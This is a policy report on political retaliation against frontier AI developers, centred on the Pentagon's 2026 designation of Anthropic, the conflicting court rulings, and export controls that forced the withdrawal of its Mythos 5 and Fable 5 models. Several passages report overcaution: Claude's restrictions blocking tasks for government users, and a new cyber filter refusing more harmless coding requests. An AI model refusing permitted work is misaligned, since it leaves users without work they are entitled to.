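# Insulating frontier AI oversight from political retaliation against individual developers

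## What is political retaliation against an AI developer, and what would insulation mean?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. Only a handful exist, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments deal with them in several roles at once. The US federal government, for example, buys their models, tests some before release, controls their export and can investigate the companies. In this report, an oversight body is any public office that tests, licenses, restricts, investigates or sanctions frontier developers.

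Governments have good reasons to want such powers. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, and officials may learn of a danger that they cannot discuss in public. But officials could also use a power to keep dangerous models off the market to block a critic's model. The United States had two disputes of this kind in 2026. In March, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused a contract term. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models so broadly that the company had to withdraw them altogether. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) grants that the government had grounds to worry about cyberattacks, but objects that officials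 acted without published standards and seemed to concentrate on one company when its competitors may have been in the same position.

The institutional question is whether a government can keep these powers and yet lose the ability to settle scores with them.

### Retaliation and what resembles it

Retaliation means official action against a firm that the government would not have taken but for the firm's speech, politics or lawful refusal to cooperate. An official may dislike a company intensely and still have a sound case against it. The action counts as retaliation only if the official would not have taken it without that dislike.

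US courts apply a version of this test to speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two suits over the Pentagon's measures, sets out the test. Anthropic must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's conduct would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that conduct. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

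The definition above is broader than free-speech law because it includes retaliation for lawfully refusing to cooperate. For example, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's decision in the parallel suit, a majority of the judges rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, reasoning that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

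If "lawful refusal" is read too literally, though, every lost sale counts as retaliation. A department that wants a model without usage restrictions may buy from a firm that offers one, and even the California court, which ruled mostly for Anthropic, treated the department's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed. The court objected to the reach of the measures, which covered every federal agency and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. It classed this as an exercise of the state's sovereign power to regulate, not its contractual power as a customer. As a rough distinction, a government that drops the contract whose terms a firm refused is choosing its supplier, while one that also cuts the firm off from unrelated customers appears to be penalizing it. Excluding the firm from subcontracts falls between the two and is harder to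 classify.

Separating retaliation from legitimate enforcement requires asking whether a quiet or friendly firm with the same model would have been treated the same way. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that, two weeks after the June export order, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities vetted by the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to show that Anthropic had not been singled out. De facto licensing means that firms need government permission in practice although no law requires a licence. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because OpenAI staged a launch while Anthropic had to pull models already in use. A developer's reputation for caution does not settle the question either, since a safety-minded company can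 release a dangerous model and any company has an interest in describing an unwelcome order as persecution.

Favouritism, the opposite of retaliation, is lenient or generous treatment that a firm gets for loyalty rather than on the merits. It is probably harder to detect, because the firm that benefits has no reason to sue. Wilf-Townsend expects strong temptations to favouritism if AI becomes an industry of a few "national champions", and borrows the economist Luigi Zingales's phrase "Medici vicious circle" for the result, in which firms use market power to gain political power and then use political power to gain more market power. The favoured firm could change, since a later government could favour Anthropic and punish its rivals.

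Capture, by contrast, means that an industry controls its own regulator. Firms achieve it by lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, treats the politically driven regulator as the inverse of capture. A body with enough power over the laboratories could demand secret access to their systems, or retaliate against those that fall out of favour. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large firms may be content with government by discretion and dealmaking as long as they feel sure of their own access. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other, because a regulator cut off from politicians may end up hearing only from the industry.

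### Which powers can reach a single firm

In the United States the relevant powers lie with many different offices.

- Procurement belongs to each federal agency. Under a 2018 statute an agency head can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds, and the Secretary of Defense has a separate power of this kind for national security systems.
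- The Commerce Department administers the export controls that it used in June to restrict foreign access to AI models.
- Pre-release review falls mainly to the National Security Agency, which assesses models' cyber capabilities under an executive order of June 2026, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which, as the consultancy EY notes, has voluntary early-access agreements with several developers.
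- The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission can all open investigations, as can congressional committees and state attorneys general.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission review mergers and can sue to block them, while a committee under the Treasury Secretary screens foreign investment.
- State and local authorities issue most permits for data centres and power plants, and federal agencies come in where a project touches federal land or protected waters.
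- Public threats need no statute, so the president and any senior official can make them.

In February, President Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. According to evidence before the California court, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear or doubt after the government's measures.

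Officials can also have influence beyond their formal powers. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. This limits what any single reform can do. Even if the testing office were perfectly insulated, a hostile government could still use export controls, procurement and its other powers against a developer.

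### Why frontier AI is easy to aim at

Unfair treatment of a frontier AI developer is hard to detect because there are only a handful of these developers, each releasing different models at different times, so there is hardly any normal pattern to compare it with. If a city inspector persecuted one restaurant, the difference would show up in a comparison with the city's thousands of other restaurants.

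The government is also a large customer whose choices influence other customers. Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. But it estimated the damage from the full set of Pentagon and presidential measures at multiple billions of dollars of 2026 revenue, because contractors and other firms that work with the government would have had to stop buying from it too.

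Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence. Wilf-Townsend observes that the executive branch can easily declare a model unfit for release in terms nobody can check, and that in June the public had to weigh the government's undisclosed evidence against the company's self-interested reply. The June executive order makes secrecy routine. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order provides for a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since a published account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help attackers.

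Even when all the evidence is public, experts have no agreed measure of when a model is too dangerous to release, and they cannot fully inspect what a model has learned. Officials can therefore allege hidden flaws in any developer's models. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as the only ground specific to Anthropic.

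Loose standards leave officials wide discretion. The June order provides for developers to give "trusted partners" early access to new models but, as Just Security points out, never defines the term. The government reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Procurement law now gives officials more discretion too. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court read the 2018 statute as requiring no hostile intent, so a supplier's openly stated contract terms can help make it count as a security risk. CCIA's members sell to the government and have a stake in a narrower reading, but the dissenting judge raised much the same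 concern.

### Setting the rules and picking the targets

Insulation means legal and practical barriers between elected politicians and decisions about particular firms. Politicians can be kept out of these decisions and still shape general AI policy.

Suppose a law requires any model able to attack computer systems above a stated level to pass a test of its safeguards before release. Elected politicians can debate the level, tighten it after a serious attack, set the fines, or repeal the law, all of which is general policy direction. Telling the testers to fail one company's model, or to open a rival's file first, is direction in an individual case, which insulation tries to prevent. In June 2026, Axios described the US approach as nearly the opposite, a "shadow AI policy" of company-specific interventions with few published standards.

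The distinction is less clear in practice. The industry is so small that a legislature can single out a company without naming it, by setting a threshold that only that company's model exceeds. Some individual decisions also seem bound to stay with the executive. Wilf-Townsend thinks a government would be unlikely to hand national security reviews to outsiders, and unwise to do so, but favors having independent experts do the routine testing so that fewer decisions pass through highly discretionary channels such as export controls.

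In *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, Jamison (2026) describes a regulator's independence as a bundle of features and rejects the common view that a regulator is either independent or not. The features are fixed terms for leaders, limits on their removal, a mandate in statute, appeal to the courts, and procedures that separate decisions on cases from daily politics. No agency has all of them, and what matters is how much political pressure they withstand together. Formal independence, the protection that a body's statute gives it, can also differ from actual independence, which is how far the body decides without political direction in practice. Jamison's example is the Federal Communications Commission, whose practical autonomy varies while its statutory status stays the same. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), one attempt to score independence,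 rates oversight bodies on their freedom from political and corporate influence and, in the same item, on their legal authority, since an independent office offers little protection if it cannot investigate or fine anyone.

Commentators disagree about how much it matters to lose for-cause removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a federal trade commissioner despite a law limiting such removals. In Wilf-Townsend's view, this rules out an independent federal AI agency. A month before the ruling, Jamison argued that the fight over dismissals misses the larger point, and that clearer statutes, stricter procedure and more disclosure could make up for part of the loss.

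### The barrier cannot tell good motives from bad

Every feature in the bundle reduces accountability, the duty of an oversight body to explain its decisions to someone who can correct or sanction it. In a democracy, that someone is usually an elected politician, acting through one or two intermediaries.

Suppose a testing office has cleared a model, and a minister then receives intelligence that a criminal group has found a way around the model's safeguards. If the law keeps ministers out of individual cases, this minister has to persuade the testers, who may be slow, wrong, or too close to the company. The same law stops a minister who simply wants to hurt a critic. It can't allow the first minister to intervene and block the second, because both will cite security and their requests can look identical from outside.

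A rule that forbids only retaliatory motives, as US free-speech law roughly does, relies on courts to establish motive after the event. Anthropic waited four weeks for a preliminary injunction in California and six months for judgment, and the appeals court then ruled against it on the related designation. Barriers that work in advance avoid this delay because they do not depend on motive.

There is a case for insulation despite its drawbacks. Jamison argues on economic grounds that once firms have made large investments they cannot undo, governments are tempted to change the terms, and investors who foresee this put in less money. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes a constitutional argument that AI laws should work whoever governs, because no party's allies stay in power forever. The essay concedes that spreading authority around can also slow a future administration that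 needs to carry out a good policy quickly, but still prefers to err on that side. Wilf-Townsend is warier and considers absolute independence neither achievable nor a worthwhile goal, given how much the public has at stake in the industry. Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about how often governments will want to hurt a particular firm and how quickly a model could do harm that only a government would step in to stop.

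## Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views, and what did the courts decide?

Two federal courts examined the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 and disagreed about its motive. A trial judge in California found that officials had set out to make an example of a critic. Two of the three judges on an appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic over a contract term. Neither ruling is final. Much of the conflict arises because the courts judged different measures under different statutes, but they also read some of the same evidence about motive in opposite ways.

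### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. The terms for Pentagon work were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

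In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every AI contract the department signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, traded drafts by email from December to early March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei defended those two by arguing that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered, more than once, to help the department move to another supplier.

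Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and gave an interview to the New York Times on February 12. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence, and take Claude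 without the limits. Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted.

In a post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". He directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk, and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies began to comply the same day. The State Department told staff in a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

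The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on two statutes. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation that day. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued.

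### How Judge Lin applied the retaliation test

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear cases under one of the statutes. The other suit went to Rita Lin, a trial judge in California. On March 26 she issued a preliminary injunction suspending the president's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

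The First Amendment test begins with protected speech, and the government argued that there was none, only a disagreement over contract terms. Judge Lin answered that people can negotiate a contract and speak about a public question at the same time, and that limits on military AI are plainly a public question. She drew on *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court had refused to treat pressure on a group's business relationships as involving only "nonexpressive activity". This principle matters to AI developers because a government that wants to quiet a company will rarely ban its essays but can go after its customers.

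The government did not dispute the second step, that its conduct would deter an ordinary person from speaking again. Lin cited a brief in which 38 people working in AI wrote that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. Lin also cited a brief from trade associations whose members feared the same treatment.

Lin found direct evidence of motive in the two posts and in Michael's memo, which was supposed to make the technical case. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic used the talks for its "own public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing was further evidence, since the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement. Lin could see little reason to announce it on social media before any formal process had begun, except to make a public example of the company.

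The burden of proof then moved to the government, whose lawyers argued that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused the clause but said nothing publicly. They noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered nothing until it refused the clause. Lin replied that Anthropic's usage limits were just as old. They had been in force for two years while the company received security clearances and praise, and nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

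Lin also emphasized the "very close" email. It is hard to see why Michael was trying to close a deal with Anthropic on March 4 if he believed on March 2 that it was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. The government argued that continued talks proved the dispute was not about speech. Lin thought they showed a contract negotiation going fairly well alongside a public punishment, and she allowed that officials might have quietly signed a deal once the punishment was done. Later events also fit poorly with the government's account. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

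Lin's conclusion is open to some doubt because Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, and made it conditional on Anthropic refusing the clause. Anthropic might therefore have been designated even if it had refused without speaking publicly. Lin's answer, that the threat itself came only after press coverage began, is a reasonable inference but hardly proof. Her finding looks much more secure for the wider measures. A disagreement about autonomous weapons does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to give up Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for payroll.

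Courts usually give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or customer, under a balancing test named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that the test did not apply to measures this broad and that Anthropic would win under it anyway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

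### The missing hearing and the misused statute

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government owes a company a fair procedure if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Except in an emergency, the government must give the company notice and a chance to reply beforehand. Lin saw no emergency, because the department itself decides when to install new versions of Claude.

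A hearing might have changed the outcome. Michael's main worry was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's officers explained under oath that a deployed model is static, that the company cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on the claim. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, a risk that applies to any supplier's model.

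The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly.

The department also skipped several of the law's procedural safeguards. The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he considered, but the six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees discussed none. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The department said a reorganization had moved the job to his office, but it had not changed the rule. Keeping the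 person who assesses a supplier separate from the person who negotiates with it is one of the few legal safeguards against a dispute leading to a sanction.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic fared worst in court. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and asked the court to assume that the secretary had not meant what he wrote, which Lin declined to do. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. The relief she granted still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

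### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The second designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case ran. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during an armed conflict. The same three judges decided the case on September 25. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

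The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. As CCIA describes the opinion, the majority gave these verbs neutral dictionary meanings, in which to manipulate is to skilfully arrange or control and to deny is to decline to allow. Under those definitions, Anthropic qualifies because it trains restrictions into Claude. Its good intentions make no difference because the law concerns, in the majority's words, "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

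The majority also took the Pentagon's worries more seriously than Lin had. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discounted it because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the record identified as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. The appeals court thought the episode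 had still left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Anthropic repeated that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It also held that urgency justified acting without a hearing first. It considered any error in the notice harmless because the department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider.

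Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, presents the majority's reasoning on free speech at length. The judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but they found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had responded by giving it more work. Amodei's January essay did not end the talks. The department acted only when the company refused the clause. The judges acknowledged the "pungent" language in Hegseth's post, but thought such rhetoric was a poor guide to whether an official action is lawful, and noted that the post did complain about access to Claude and how Anthropic did business.

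Henderson dissented on statutory grounds, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She thought the legislative history, with its concern about "nefarious actors", supported this reading. The statute would therefore not cover an honest contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes. She also warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

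Henderson did not decide the free-speech question because she thought the law gave Hegseth no authority to act. So only three judges, across two courts, have decided whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and they split two to one.

### Why similar facts produced opposite results

The two statutes look alike but differ at most of the points that decided the cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
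|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| What it protects | national security systems | covered information technology in any agency |
| Safeguard before exclusion | written finding and explanation to Congress | written finding, plus notice to the supplier unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |

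The appeals court and Lin don't really contradict each other on what the statutes mean. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

The courts also reviewed different measures. The appeals court considered only the exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin also had the president's government-wide order and Hegseth's boycott before her. The government agreed that she should consider the measures together, which made the exclusion look less like a purchasing decision.

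The courts also differed on deference. The majority in Washington gave the department extra latitude on national security assessments. Lin accepted that she owed deference, but wanted some articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands what an AI model has learned. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao at the May 19 hearing calling Claude "a fundamental black box", as a reason the department might see a risk. Lin thought this weakened the case against Anthropic, since every rival's model is a black box too.

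None of this fully explains why the courts disagreed about motive. In its February 26 statement, Anthropic both refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government, so the order of events cannot show which of the two provoked the response. A lot therefore depends on who has to prove what. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The appeals court said Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, and found no connection at all. A higher court could accept both readings of the statutes and would still have to choose between these accounts of why Hegseth acted.

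The remedies also differed. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and ordered an injunction. She noted that when the D.C. Circuit finds only procedural errors, it has tended to send the designation back to the agency and leave it in force in the meantime. It did so in August for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A partial win in that court might therefore have left Anthropic excluded.

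### The Pentagon's best case

The government's position does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the most persuasive version of its case. Joel Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

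A commander may have to plan an operation with software whose supplier restricts certain uses. Someone has to decide whether a particular strike counts as "autonomous" or a particular search as "mass surveillance", and the supplier may disagree. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, few armed forces would accept such an arrangement from any supplier. There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government, since voters can remove it if it misuses lawful powers, whereas Anthropic is unelected.

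The argument also helps explain why cancelling the contract might not have been enough. Defence contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and still depend on it. Lin answered that the ordinary rules on suspending and debarring contractors already cover subcontractors. She was partly right, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which may include much of what Anthropic sells.

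Seen this way, even the Defense Production Act threat makes some sense. A defence secretary could reasonably consider a supplier both essential and a danger if the military badly needs it and cannot fully direct it. Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company essential one day and a danger the next, but the inconsistency is serious only if the alleged danger is sabotage, which the department had to show under section 3252.

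The argument has weaknesses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and had offered to help with a handover, and the Pentagon tests each version of the model before using it. The argument is also only about military systems. It supports ending the contract, and probably keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department, but it gives no reason to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies or contractors' private business. Since Anthropic's refusal was lawful, those broader measures count as retaliation whichever court was right about the role of speech. It is harder to say whether the narrower exclusion that survived on appeal was also retaliation.

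### What it cost and how long relief took

Nobody has measured Anthropic's actual losses. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 if all the measures stayed in force, including 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Before the injunction, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then.

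That injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a federal court. In Washington, Anthropic lost 200 days after filing, and the section 4713 designation was in force the whole time. The Pentagon may currently keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling bars the boycott and protects Anthropic's access to the agencies it covers.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record describes different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He notes that the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases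 since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that both rulings could face years of appeals.

### What a lawsuit can protect

The litigation achieved more than the split result suggests, and it shows that a company with good lawyers can get real help from a court when the government is openly hostile. The government had to file its evidence on a public docket, where its central technical claim was discredited. It also admitted that the boycott had no legal basis. The injunction stopped the most damaging measures before most of the predicted losses occurred.

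But Lin had unusually good evidence. The president and the defence secretary had said publicly what they thought of Anthropic, and Michael had put complaints about the company's press relations into an official risk assessment. If a more careful official had written only about contract terms and posted nothing, a judge would have had little evidence beyond the sequence of events, which the appeals court read in the government's favour.

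Officials can also choose their legal tools. After these rulings, a department that wants to exclude an awkward supplier has an obvious reason to use section 4713, which has the broader definition and sends the supplier to a court that has already accepted it. Officials can also use a power that the lawsuit did not cover. In June, while Lin's injunction was in force, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Whatever the merits of that order, the injunction did not apply to it.

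Courts have even less power over decisions that nobody announces. A judge who strikes down a boycott still cannot make the Pentagon buy Claude or make a nervous contractor keep using it. Lin observed that the department could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly declining to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. Those companies would have trouble proving why they lost the work. If another developer sees what happened to Anthropic and privately accepts the government's terms, courts will have no case to decide.

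## How did the release of frontier models come to depend on executive permission?

At the start of June 2026, a US company could release an AI model without asking the federal government. By the end of the month, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with officials over which customers could use their newest models, although Congress had passed no law requiring them to.

### An order that disclaims licensing

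In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The director must consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

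Developers can then volunteer for a review. They may ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't limit the time between that early release and the public one. The White House had shelved an earlier draft in May. That draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

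The order's section on these reviews ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House repeated the point on social media, saying that overseeing all new models would chill free speech and innovation. PBS quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen.

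The denial applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Another clause rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thinks the voluntary review has become compulsory can't use the denial as grounds to sue. As Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute. But the administration did have statutes on exports and procurement. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that agencies could impose the review through federal purchasing.

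### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days, largely from anonymous sources. On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat they did not describe.

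The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's researchers. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) described threats of criminal and civil penalties.

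Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and even a foreign student in Ohio using Fable for help with an essay would have put it in breach of the order. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company was last valued at more than $900 billion and had recently filed to go public, according to Fortune (2026).

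Daily negotiations followed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He also exempted foreign nationals who worked for those organizations or for Anthropic, but left the controls on Fable in place. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, but was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos.

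By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The precise terms of these promises are secret, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

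### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

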